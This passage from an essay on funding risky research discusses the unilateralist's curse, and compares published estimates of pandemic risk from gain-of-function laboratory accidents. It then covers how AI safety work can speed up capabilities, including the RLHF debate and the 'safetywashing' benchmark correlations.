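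Joint funding can also affect which projects go ahead. If ten foundations each choose a balanced portfolio from the same list of promising ideas, they may all fund projects that depend on the same method or supplier. Each portfolio would look diversified, but together the foundations would have replaced many separate hazards with a shared one. Ibragimov and colleagues' warning applies more directly here than to joint funding of projects that would have gone ahead anyway.

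### When one approval is enough

Funders who decide separately create a different problem. Suppose a project would do more harm than good, and each of ten foundations could pay for it alone. If each has a 5% chance of wrongly approving it, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^10 = 40%.

This is the same calculation as for severe harm among independent projects, with mistaken approvals in place of accidents. With 20 foundations, the chance of at least one mistaken approval rises to 64%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the *unilateralist's curse* in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It arises when any member of a group can act alone, even if no one is selfish or biased. In their model, each person's estimate of a project's value equals the true value plus a random error, which is equally likely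 to be positive or negative. Each person goes ahead if their estimate is positive, so whether the project happens depends on the most optimistic person's estimate.

One of their examples is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. Many people could have released wild rabbits there. Thomas Austin, a grazier, did so in 1859, reportedly expecting little harm, and the rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

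Auctions have a similar problem, the *winner's curse*, in which the winner may have paid too much. Armstrong (2016) begins *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* with this comparison. The average of many independent estimates tends to be close to the truth, but the highest estimate tends to be too high, and by a larger margin when more people bid.

Requiring all funders to agree would reverse the curse, replacing a bias toward funding with a bias toward rejection, because a single refusal could stop a project. If ten foundations must all agree, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a good project, the chance that at least one of them blocks it is about 40%.

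The 40% figure depends on the foundations making mistakes independently, but they may read the same reports and consult the same experts. If about half of each foundation's 5% chance of error comes from a shared source, the formula for shared hazards gives a 24% chance that at least one approves the project. But there is also a 2.5% chance that the shared source leads all ten to approve it, and they would not discover the mistake by consulting one another.

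### Three remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which people in this position act alone less often, just enough to cancel the bias. One way to follow it is to share evidence and reasoning before deciding. Sharing may remove the disagreement, but funders do not always know who else is considering a project, and well-informed people can still disagree. When the decision is whether to publish hazardous information, sharing the details may itself be dangerous.

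A funder can also correct her own estimate without talking to anyone. Her approval makes a difference only if everyone else refuses, so she should ask how good the project is likely to be in that case. Suppose half of all proposals are good and half are harmful, and each of three funders judges any proposal correctly 95% of the time. Going by her own favourable judgement alone, a funder would conclude that the project is 95% likely to be good, but if the other two have independently rejected it, it is 95% likely to be harmful.

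Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious such a funder should be when the true values and the errors both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A lone funder should approve any project she estimates to be worth more than zero. With two funders, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can make this correction reliably, since the value of a real project is seldom given as a single number. Each funder also has to guess how many others are considering the project.

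Their third remedy, summarized as "comply in action, defy in thought", changes who decides without requiring anyone to change their opinion. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, because height is unrelated to optimism, though it would not protect against that person's mistakes. A more practical rule is to follow existing laws and customs. Scientists can also create new ones, as American microbiologists did in 1974 when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until they had agreed on safety guidelines at the Asilomar conference the next year.

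Funders could also hold a majority vote. If ten foundations each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly approving a project, the chance that at least six do is about 3 in a million. In simulations with five people, Bostrom and colleagues found that voting did almost as well as knowing each project's true value. Those results depend on errors being independent. If half the error is shared, as in the earlier example, a vote still reduces the chance of approving the harmful project, but only from 24% to about 2.5%. Where a vote is impossible, each funder can imagine one and go ahead only if she expects a majority would agree.

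Bostrom and colleagues leave open who should vote. If only those able to carry out a project vote, the result may favour going ahead, because people who thought the project a bad idea may never have acquired the means to do it. For example, a vote among foundations that fund hazardous pathogen research would leave out those that rejected the whole field as too dangerous. People whom an accident would harm also have a claim to be heard.

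### Whether deference blocks too much

Deference also stops good projects that most people misjudge. Suppose an unusual project would do a great deal of good, but each of ten foundations has only a 20% chance of recognising this. If they decide separately, there is an 89% chance that at least one funds it. If they require six votes out of ten, the chance that it gets funded falls to 0.6%.

Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the objection that dissidents and visionaries started much of what people now regard as progress, often against the wishes of their contemporaries. They give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers and revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most of his colleagues with access to the documents would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues admit that it is "not at all clear" that following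 their principle throughout history would have done more good than harm.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* centers its case against the principle on this admission, which it takes to mean that the historical record does not support Bostrom and colleagues. That is fair, but an unclear record does not show that acting alone has usually been beneficial either. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, perhaps because the successes were rarer but more extreme. They also point out that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included the public.

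Their main reply is that the curse could have done good in the past and still be worth removing now. If scholars were once far too deferential to authority, a bias towards acting alone would have brought them closer to the right balance. Science now rewards originality and being first, so this deference may have largely disappeared, leaving nothing to offset the curse.

The reply depends on how much deference remains, which probably varies among funders. A committee that needs a majority to approve each grant may already reject too many unusual projects, and deferring to other committees would make this worse. A single donor who can approve a grant in an afternoon has no such check. The size of the possible harm also matters. Wrongly rejecting a good project loses at most the good it would have done, and another funder can reconsider it the next year. Nobody can recall a released virus or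 a published method, and the harm from either may be far larger than any benefit the project could have had.

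## Risky pathogen research: accident rates and the size of outbreaks

The risks in the examples so far, such as 0.1% per project, are illustrative. Scientists have tried harder to measure the actual risk for research on dangerous viruses than for almost any other kind of research, yet published estimates of the chance that one laboratory starts a pandemic in a given year differ by a factor of tens of millions.

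The dispute began with H5N1 bird flu, which had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it but rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin looked for genetic changes that would let the virus spread between mammals. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, the researchers hoped health officials could then watch for those changes in nature. Both groups made strains that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu scientists use as stand-ins for humans. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes Fouchier calling his strain "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

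A US government advisory board asked both groups to remove key details from their papers before publishing. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* records that they did not end the pause until a year later. People call this kind of work *gain-of-function* research because it gives a pathogen a new or stronger ability.

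### From an infected worker to a pandemic

For an accident to start a pandemic, someone has to catch the virus in the laboratory, and the infection then has to spread out of control. A laboratory's yearly chance of starting a pandemic is the chance of such an infection that year multiplied by the chance that the infection, once it occurs, spreads out of control.

In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby used US accident records to estimate how often laboratory workers become infected. They counted four infections over 2,044 laboratory-years at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, or 0.2% per laboratory-year. In models of flu outbreaks, one infected worker has a 5% to 60% chance of starting uncontrolled spread. Multiplying these probabilities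 gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that a laboratory works with a contagious new flu strain.

They then estimated the death toll by assuming that a new strain would infect 24% to 38% of the world, as past flu pandemics did, and kill between 1% and 60% of those infected. They give a range of two million to 1.4 billion deaths, but their own inputs put the lower figure at about 17 million. Their final result, an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year, also implies a lower figure of about 17 million.

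Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* that these averages ignore the precautions in his own laboratory. None of the recorded infections involved a virus, which he took to mean a rate of less than one viral infection per 70,000 person-years. He divided this rate by 10 to account for sealed cabinets, training and other measures, then reduced it by 65% for vaccination and by a further 80% for prompt treatment with antiviral drugs. For the ten people with access to his laboratory, he estimated less than one infection in a million years.

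He also divided the chance of spread by 100 because vaccinated and treated workers would shed less virus, by another 100 for quarantine, and by 2 because the strains had adapted to ferrets rather than humans. He concluded that his laboratory would start an outbreak less than once in 33 billion years.

| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Ratio of the upper figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection, per laboratory-year | 0.2% | 0.0001% | 2,000 |
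| Uncontrolled spread after an infection | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% | 20,000 |
| Both, per laboratory-year | 0.01% to 0.1% | at most 1 in 33 billion | about 40 million |

The estimates differ at both steps but more at the second, where the two factors of 100 account for nearly all of the gap.

### Whether anyone notices the infection

Lipsitch and Inglesby, in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, objected first to how Fouchier treated an absence of accidents. If no infections occur in n laboratory-years, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing none. For 2,044 laboratory-years, this upper limit is 0.15%, hardly lower than the 0.2% that Fouchier wanted to replace. Even 0.15% is too low a limit, since most of those laboratory-years did not involve work on viruses at biosafety level 3.

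They also called the factor of 10 for better containment arbitrary and argued that the original 0.2% already reflects vaccines and drugs because many of the laboratories in the records used them. From clinical data, they estimated that vaccination and treatment together make an infected person five to eight times less infectious, rather than 100 times.

Fouchier's more serious mistake was to multiply the failure probabilities of his safeguards as if they were independent. Drugs and quarantine both depend on someone noticing the exposure. Suppose 5% of infections go unnoticed, and each of those has a 60% chance of spreading. Even if that 60% is halved for a virus that is less contagious in humans, the overall chance that an infection spreads is at least 1.5%, 500 times Fouchier's upper figure. Assuming that laboratories with a common supplier fail independently is the same mistake.

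In 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) disclosed three incidents in which staff sent dangerous material out of a high-containment laboratory, believing it to be harmless or uncontaminated. The recipients therefore had no reason to take special precautions. Fouchier (2015) later responded to similar criticism that Dutch and American inspectors had audited his facility, and that most of the arguments apply equally to research on natural pathogens. Audits are good evidence that the cabinets work, but they provide little evidence about whether staff will send out dangerous material by mistake. His second point is fair, so laboratories working on natural pandemic strains need the same scrutiny.

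Fouchier's claim that ferret-adapted strains would spread poorly among people also weakens the case for making them. If spread among ferrets is a poor guide to spread among people, the strains are less risky, but their mutations are also less useful as warning signs.

### The Gryphon assessment

Gryphon Scientific, which the US government hired to settle the matter, mostly compared risks instead of estimating their absolute size. In *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, Casagrande (2016) reports the firm's finding that a laboratory infection was only 3% as likely in work on the SARS virus as in work on seasonal flu, which laboratories handle at a lower biosafety level. The firm also found that a modified flu strain would pose a greater pandemic risk than any known natural strain only if it spread like a pandemic strain and killed at least 5% of patients.

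A draft of the assessment did include an absolute estimate, which Klotz (2015) quotes at length in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*. Gryphon knew of no infections over 20 years in about 100 laboratories, most of them working on seasonal flu. It assumed that three had gone unreported, which gives a rate of 0.15% per laboratory-year. It estimated that about 2% of infected workers would start a local outbreak and about 20% of those outbreaks would become pandemics, so about 0.4% of infections would lead to a pandemic. For all 100 laboratories together, Gryphon estimated one pandemic every 750 to 5,000 years.

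Gryphon therefore assumed nearly the same infection rate as Lipsitch and Inglesby. Its result is lower because it put the chance of spread at 0.4% instead of 5% to 60%. That chance is lower partly because many people have some immunity to seasonal flu, but Gryphon also relied on laboratories to monitor and isolate their staff. Casagrande notes that an infection is much more likely to cause an outbreak if someone steals a virus and secretly infects a member of the public, who has no such monitoring. One such event every 50 to 200 years would add as much risk as all the accidents.

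Klotz objects to Gryphon's 2%, arguing that a single infected researcher can start a pandemic directly, which would make the risk 50 times higher. But every pandemic has to pass through a local outbreak, so that step cannot be dropped. Whether 2% is the right figure again depends on how often an infected worker goes home without anyone noticing. *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time for escape* (Klotz, 2015) collects other published estimates of the chance of spread, which run from 5% to 15% in one model and from 1% to 30% in another where the spread starts on crowded public transport.

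Gryphon had little confidence in its own figure. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) explain in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* that the firm could give only relative risks because data were missing. They found only one set of measurements of human error from biological laboratories and took most of their error rates from aerospace and nuclear power. Human error dominated the results. In one scenario, a worker was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than the exhaust fan was to fail.

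### Forty laboratories over ten years

Klotz quotes Gryphon's estimate that about 40 US research groups had done such work or were able to. If all 40 worked for ten years, they would accumulate 400 laboratory-years. With a yearly hazard q for each laboratory, the chance of at least one pandemic is 1 − (1 − q)^400:

| Estimate | Hazard per laboratory-year | Chance of at least one pandemic |
|---|---|---|
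| Fouchier, upper figure | 1 in 33 billion | about 1 in 80 million |
| Gryphon's draft, lower figure | 1 in 500,000 | 0.08% |
| Gryphon's draft, upper figure | 1 in 75,000 | 0.5% |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, lower figure | 1 in 10,000 | 3.9% |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, upper figure | 1 in 1,000 | 33% |

The last two rows probably overstate the danger from US research, because they apply to laboratories that work with virulent, contagious new strains all year. In 2014, only 18 projects funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) may have fit that description. Fouchier's row applies the precautions of one exceptionally careful laboratory to all 40 laboratories.

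If a funder is 90% confident in Fouchier's figure of 1 in 80 million and 10% confident in Lipsitch and Inglesby's upper figure of 33%, she should put the chance of at least one pandemic at 3.3%. Practically all of that comes from the estimate she considers unlikely.

Research with a small chance of starting a pandemic can still have a high expected death toll. Klotz applied Gryphon's numbers to contagious bird flu in a laboratory as safe as one that handles SARS. He put the chance of a pandemic at about 1 in 5.6 million per laboratory-year and assumed that a pandemic would kill 90 million people, which gives an average of 16 deaths per laboratory-year. He points out that no ethics board would approve a study expected to kill 16 of its human volunteers.

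Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, start from a reading of Gryphon in which the yearly risk of a pandemic from all such US research is 0.002% to 0.1%. They double it to include deliberate misuse and multiply it by four to include other countries, which gives 0.016% to 0.8% a year. Over ten years, the chance of at least one pandemic would be between 0.16% and 7.7%. These figures depend on Gryphon's guess about unreported infections. In *Beyond risk-benefit analysis*, Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie (2016) want grants to include the price of their risks, and they acknowledge that Gryphon "did not fully support the absolute risk analysis it presented".

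### What accident records miss

Several researchers have tried to catalogue accidents worldwide. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists 71 incidents, both accidental and deliberate. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell and colleagues, 2023) found published reports of 309 infected people, eight of whom died, and 16 pathogen escapes from laboratories. The counts in the two catalogues cannot simply be added or compared, because not every exposure causes an infection and not every infection spreads outside the laboratory.

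Neither catalogue gives an accident rate, because calculating one also requires the number of laboratories that had no accidents. Ritterson and Casagrande report that the United States did not know how many high-containment laboratories it had, and had no comprehensive system for recording accidents or near misses. The records Lipsitch and Inglesby used include a count of laboratories, but that count combines three biosafety levels. If level 3 laboratories made up half the total, their infection rate would be 0.4% instead of 0.2%.

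The true rate is even higher because some accidents go unreported. Laboratories fear bad publicity, and a worker who catches flu may assume she got it from her children. An analysis in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes reporting to the NIH as sporadic in past years. It also notes that workers with undetected infections go home at the end of the day, so each of these infections is a release into the community. Unrecorded infections are therefore the most likely to start an outbreak.

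Fouchier draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. He knows of no recorded release in more than a century of flu research, including decades with hardly any containment. The possible exception is the Russian flu of 1977, which some scientists attribute to a laboratory accident. Fouchier replies that researchers were also testing live strains on people in vaccine trials at the time, so nobody can say that the virus escaped from a modern high-containment laboratory. But vaccine trials are also research. If the epidemic came from a trial or a laboratory accident, research has already caused one global outbreak, and a record of dozens of small accidents would be a poor guide to the total harm.

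### Laboratories, staff or hours

Whether splitting research among more laboratories adds risk depends on what the hazard increases with. Fouchier counts people with permission to enter a laboratory, which gives one infection per 17,500 person-years in the US records for level 3 laboratories. Lipsitch and Inglesby prefer to count hours worked. One US institute recorded three infections in 634,500 hours, or about one per 100 years of full-time work, which is more than 150 times the rate by Fouchier's measure.

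The two rates come from different periods and places, but much of the gap probably exists because many people with permission to enter seldom do. Hours are the better measure for spills and needle injuries, which happen when someone is handling something. Gryphon reasoned similarly that a worker overfills a tube equally often whatever it contains. This suggests that λ, the exponent linking a project's funding to its chance of a triggering event, is close to 1 for infections at the bench.

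Each laboratory still adds some risk, as the CDC incidents suggest, because each has its own procedures for sending out samples. Splitting the work among more laboratories therefore probably raises the risk, though by much less than in proportion to their number, while funding more experiments raises it roughly in proportion. No published data test this directly, and differences between pathogens and containment levels may well matter more. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, measure a programme of ten laboratories over a decade in laboratory-years. At 0.2% per laboratory-year, the at-least-one formula gives an 18% chance that somebody gets infected.

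A funder should also count laboratories she does not pay for. In the case studies Gryphon examined, a discovery in virology spread to between one and 70 additional groups worldwide within 10 to 15 years, so a single grant can lead to hundreds of laboratory-years of work elsewhere.

### How large an outbreak can become

On Gryphon's figures for seasonal flu, about 980 of every 1,000 infected workers would start no outbreak, 16 would start one that stayed local and four would start a pandemic. Outcomes vary this much because each new case can cause more. An outbreak dies out if each case infects fewer than one other person on average. If the average is above one, the outbreak can keep growing until people change their behaviour or too few remain to infect. When the average is close to one, outbreak sizes in the standard mathematical model have a tail index of 0.5. Casagrande found that making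 bird flu contagious enough to raise the average above one vastly increases the chance that an outbreak escapes control, unless measures such as social distancing are strong.

The best-known estimate of the tail of the outbreak size distribution comes from natural epidemics. In *Tail risk of contagious diseases*, Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb (2020) studied 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. They estimated a tail index of about 0.6, which means an epidemic with at least ten times the death toll is only about a quarter as likely. The index stayed below 1 when they varied doubtful death tolls between low and high estimates and rescaled old epidemics to today's population.

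Because no epidemic can kill more people than exist, Cirillo and Taleb stretch the scale of deaths before they fit the tail. With a population H and a small minimum toll L, they replace each toll Y with

L − H × ln((H − Y)/(H − L)).

If H is eight billion, a toll of 100 million becomes 100.6 million, a toll of seven billion becomes about 17 billion, and a toll equal to the whole population becomes infinite. Because the transformed tolls have no upper limit, an ordinary heavy-tailed model can fit them. Converting the result back to real deaths gives a finite mean, which is higher than the average of the observed epidemics because it allows for disasters larger than any on record.

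The physicist Álvaro Corral (2021) reanalysed the same data in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*. He agreed that a power law can fit them, but found that a log-normal distribution, which has a finite mean, fits about equally well. He could not distinguish simulated log-normal epidemics from the real ones. The data cover only 72 epidemics, few of them very large, which is too little to determine whether the tail is heavy enough for the diversification reversal to occur.

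Natural pandemics are only a proxy for research accidents. Historians are more likely to record large epidemics than small ones, and most of those on the list struck people who had no modern medicine. A laboratory accident starts with a known pathogen and a worker whom doctors may be monitoring, which makes early control easier. But the laboratory may be in a large city with an airport, and it may be working with a strain to which nobody is immune. The historical data also do not show how often an accident causes at least 1,000 deaths.

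Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate the risk of deliberate misuse from attacks instead of epidemics. They cite a power-law index of about 0.5 for terrorism with chemical and biological weapons and 0.41 for wars. With an index of 0.5, one attack in about 70,000 would kill more than five billion people. Most recorded biological attacks killed nobody, so this estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, and they acknowledge that the method is naive.

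Additional experiments raise the chance of a pandemic whatever the tail index, so a funder needs the index mainly to judge whether any expected benefit could justify the risk.

### Stopping a whole line of work

Governments and scientists sometimes try to stop a whole line of biological research instead of judging each project, as microbiologists did with some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974. In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the government lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review for research that enhances potential pandemic pathogens.

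In May 2025, President Trump went further with an executive order that ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, and suspended it in the United States until the government had a new policy. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The NIH then suspended dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis, which shows that the order's reach depends heavily on how "dangerous" is defined. The White House science office had 120 days to write the new policy, but missed the deadline in September 2025.

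The benefits are still disputed. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a review by the US Congress's audit office, found that such work has advanced knowledge of how pathogens infect people and spread, but found no broad agreement on how far it has led directly to vaccines. GAO also called on the health department to publish more about how it assesses and reduces the risks. Lipsitch and Inglesby argue that the relevant benefit is only what these experiments achieve beyond the safer flu research that the same money could fund. By that test, even a small risk can be too high if the safer work would achieve nearly as much.

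Many biological molecules can exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, and all known organisms use the same form of each. A mirror bacterium, which does not exist yet, would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such a bacterium might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and that the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not affect it. They expected building one to take at least a decade. They recommended that nobody build one unless strong evidence shows that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to support the attempt.

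Some of the 38 had hoped to build mirror cells, and one of them, the biologist Kate Adamala, gave up her work towards one. Scientists, funders and policy specialists discussed the proposal at meetings in Paris and Manchester during 2025. Stopping now would sacrifice less than halting flu research, because no laboratory has a mirror organism and the most useful products do not require a living cell. These products include mirror molecules, which the body breaks down slowly and which could make longer-lasting drugs. Deciding which steps towards a mirror cell to stop is harder, since some of the same tools would also help chemists make those drugs.

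## AI safety research: capabilities spillover, publication and testing accidents

A funder can refuse to support the creation of a mirror bacterium because everyone can recognise the end product. It is harder to decide which AI safety projects to refuse, since much of what makes a system safer also makes it more useful. The field is also growing fast. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 34 AI safety papers in 2020 (0.5% of accepted papers) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%) at the conferences it examined.

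Suppose each paper had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to severe harm. The chance that at least one would do so is then 0.3% for the papers of 2020 and 12% for those of 2025. The 1 in 10,000 figure is invented because nobody has measured the real hazard, which probably differs a great deal between capabilities spillover, hazardous publication and testing accidents.

### How safety work speeds up capabilities

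General capabilities are the abilities that help an AI system with almost any task, such as reasoning, planning and following instructions. A safety method can improve these abilities directly. It can also bring in revenue that pays for larger models. For example, a company cannot easily sell a chatbot that insults its customers, so a method that stops the insults increases sales. Research into how models work may also give other people ideas for building better ones.

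Safety work can also lead a company to release a system it would otherwise have held back. If the work fixes every fault that shows up in testing but misses one that appears only in a more powerful system, the company may wrongly believe the system is safe and go ahead. This matters less if each improvement makes a disaster a little less likely or less severe, because the work then still helps. But if a system is dangerous until the last fault is gone, fixing nearly all of them could be worse than fixing none, because the company would be more likely to release it.

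*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) points out that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique when it has a low *safety tax*, meaning that it is easy to implement and reduces general capability only slightly. A technique that improves the product has a negative tax, so companies will adopt it most readily. A funder looking for safety work that companies will use is therefore likely to find work with a lot of capabilities spillover.

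### The dispute over human feedback

The most disputed example is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer. The developer then trains the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. Paul Christiano, who worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017, saw it as a first step towards supervising AI on tasks whose results people cannot easily judge. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch.

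Christiano defended the work in early 2023 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until they have built the basic solutions, and that more ambitious proposals use the same components. He also thought the spillover was small, because training a model to imitate good conversations would have worked nearly as well and companies would have developed RLHF eventually. His "wild" guess was that his own work on RLHF and early language models brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

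A critic in the discussion that followed credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success, and estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as an extra $10 billion investment in AI capabilities. The critic thought that imitation would have given OpenAI much less control over what the chatbot said, especially on controversial subjects. Anthropic was the only other laboratory with its own RLHF system, and it employed many of the same people, so the critic also doubted that others would soon have done the work.

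OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that reviewers had rated highly, and trained text-davinci-003 with RLHF, so comparing them gives a rough indication of RLHF's effect. Christiano saw a real but modest difference between them. Another participant had found the older model unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT clearly better. Neither observation isolates the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI may also have trained the models on different data.

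The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so the $10 billion attributed to ChatGPT would have added 2% to 5%. Christiano agreed that this was plausible. He guessed that such an increase would bring forward artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. He estimated that the ChatGPT release as a whole brought it forward by one to four weeks.

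The critic thought this money would speed up general AI three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards building such systems. If the effect grows in proportion, a speed-up of one or two weeks becomes three to ten weeks, which is still a fairly small disagreement for this subject. The larger disagreement is about unlikely but extreme effects, since the critic also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between AI companies.

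Another commenter objected that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had no benefit either. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters. He is right, but timing matters for the harms as well as the benefits. The work's net benefit depends on whether having RLHF early helped safety researchers more than a few extra weeks before general AI would have, and nobody in the exchange had data on that.

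### What safety benchmarks measure

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how closely common safety benchmarks track general capability. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation between models. They then calculated the correlation between the models' rankings on this score and on each safety benchmark, where 100% means the rankings are identical and −100% means they are opposite.

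| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats demographic groups alike | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids seeking power or doing harm in text games | −49.9% |
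| Sycophancy | It does not simply repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first four safety benchmarks in the table follow general capability at least as closely as an ordinary capability test does. A company could raise its scores on these four by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress in safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". More capable models did worse on the last two benchmarks.

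These correlations show that more capable models score higher on some safety tests. They do not measure spillover, which is the effect of safety research on capability. A project could raise TruthfulQA scores by making a model more knowledgeable in general, or by a fix that helps only with that kind of question. To tell which, a researcher would have to run both the safety test and the capability tests on one model before and after applying the safety method. Even that would miss any effect of the research on investment.

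Later studies suggest that the connection depends on what a benchmark tests. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models choose harmful actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and how highly users rate a model.

The choice of score also affects how closely a safety benchmark tracks general capability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied benchmarks for *agents*, AI systems that use tools and carry out tasks over many steps. In one of them, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of agents' behaviour are safe. The score's correlation with a test of general knowledge was 0.71 when it gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records, but 0.16 when it counted only the safe records that the model had identified correctly.

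The second figure was 0.85 for the first nine models that Wang and colleagues tested, but fell to 0.16 as they added more. A funder should therefore be wary of both high and low correlations from a handful of models. The benchmark's main score also has a weakness, because a program that calls every record unsafe would get 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models that gave usable answers.

### Choosing projects with less spillover

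One response is to fund only research that makes systems safer than general progress would have made them anyway. Ren and colleagues call this *differential safety progress*, and they recommend reporting how each new safety benchmark correlates with capability. A stricter rule would reject any project that noticeably raises general capabilities. Many projects would still qualify. For example, methods that protect an image classifier against pictures designed to fool it seldom make it more accurate on ordinary pictures.

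However, the strict rule could exclude some of the most useful work. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* proposes deliberately speeding up certain capabilities because they would help safety research most. Its example is conceptual reasoning, which is reasoning about questions, such as those in philosophy, that have no known answers to check against. Whether this is a good trade depends on how well the ability can be confined to such questions, because a model that reasons better about philosophy may well reason better about how to design its successor.

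The Foresight Institute, which awards about $5 million a year in AI safety grants, has invited proposals for open-source AI agents that read papers, generate hypotheses and run experiments. Safety researchers could use such agents, but so could anyone working on capabilities. Whether a reviewer accepts such a proposal may therefore depend on whether they judge it by its purpose or by its likely users.

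Some grantmakers who support alignment research say they look for spillover when they assess applications. They also admit they have not kept good records of which past grants turned out to be harmful, so they cannot say how well their screening works. Refusing a grant also has risks, because an applicant who cannot get money for independent safety research may join an AI company's capabilities team.

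The good and bad effects of many grants are likely to average out only if the grants succeed or fail independently and none can do extreme harm. Suppose a funder makes 100 independent grants, each with a 65% chance of doing one unit of good and a 35% chance of doing one unit of harm. The chance that they do more harm than good overall is below 0.1%. But if all 100 depend on the same theory of how AI will develop and succeed or fail together, the chance is 35%. And if one grant did 1,000 units of harm, it would outweigh any good the others did.

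### A small steady cost or a rare disaster

Most spillover probably does small, steady harm. Safety researchers are not trying to speed up capabilities, and they are far outnumbered by people who are. One rough guess is that if a tenth of all AI researchers worked on safety and ignored spillover, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. This harm does not depend on a triggering event, so the heavy-tail model does not describe it. The funder can subtract it from each project's benefit, along with the cost of the grant.

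Even a small speed-up can make a very large harm more likely. Suppose an extra year of preparation would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point (an invented figure). Losing four weeks would then raise the chance by about 0.08 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, that is about six million expected deaths. To be worth doing, research that brought general AI forward by four weeks would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.08 percentage points in some other way.

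This reasoning resembles Clancy's calculation for science as a whole, and it depends on what people would do with the extra time. Christiano expects most of the useful safety work to happen when AI systems are close to being dangerous, because researchers can then study the real problems. He also argues that holding back now could lead to a faster, more abrupt catch-up later. If he is right, losing four weeks now does much less harm than losing them when systems are close to being dangerous.

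When many projects each contribute a little to the speed-up, the increase in risk is proportional to the work done, and the size of the catastrophe doesn't depend on any grant. In the earlier rule, this means λ is 1 and κ is 0, so only the total budget matters, not how the funder divides it.

The exception is a single method that removes an obstacle for the whole industry. If RLHF did for ChatGPT what the critic believes, a few researchers caused far more spillover than thousands of others combined. Splitting a budget could then raise the risk, as with other findings that anyone can copy. The heavy-tail model fits this case better, but one disputed example is not enough to estimate a tail index. The example does suggest that a funder should pay most attention to easily copied methods that solve a problem keeping companies from selling their products.

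### Whether to publish safety findings

A safety method that stays inside one company protects only that company's users. If the company publishes it, other developers can adopt it and outsiders can look for mistakes. Secrecy can therefore lead to deaths. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* cites several reported suicides that it attributes to absent or faulty alignment in chatbots, and warns that models without safeguards are much easier for criminals and terrorists to use.

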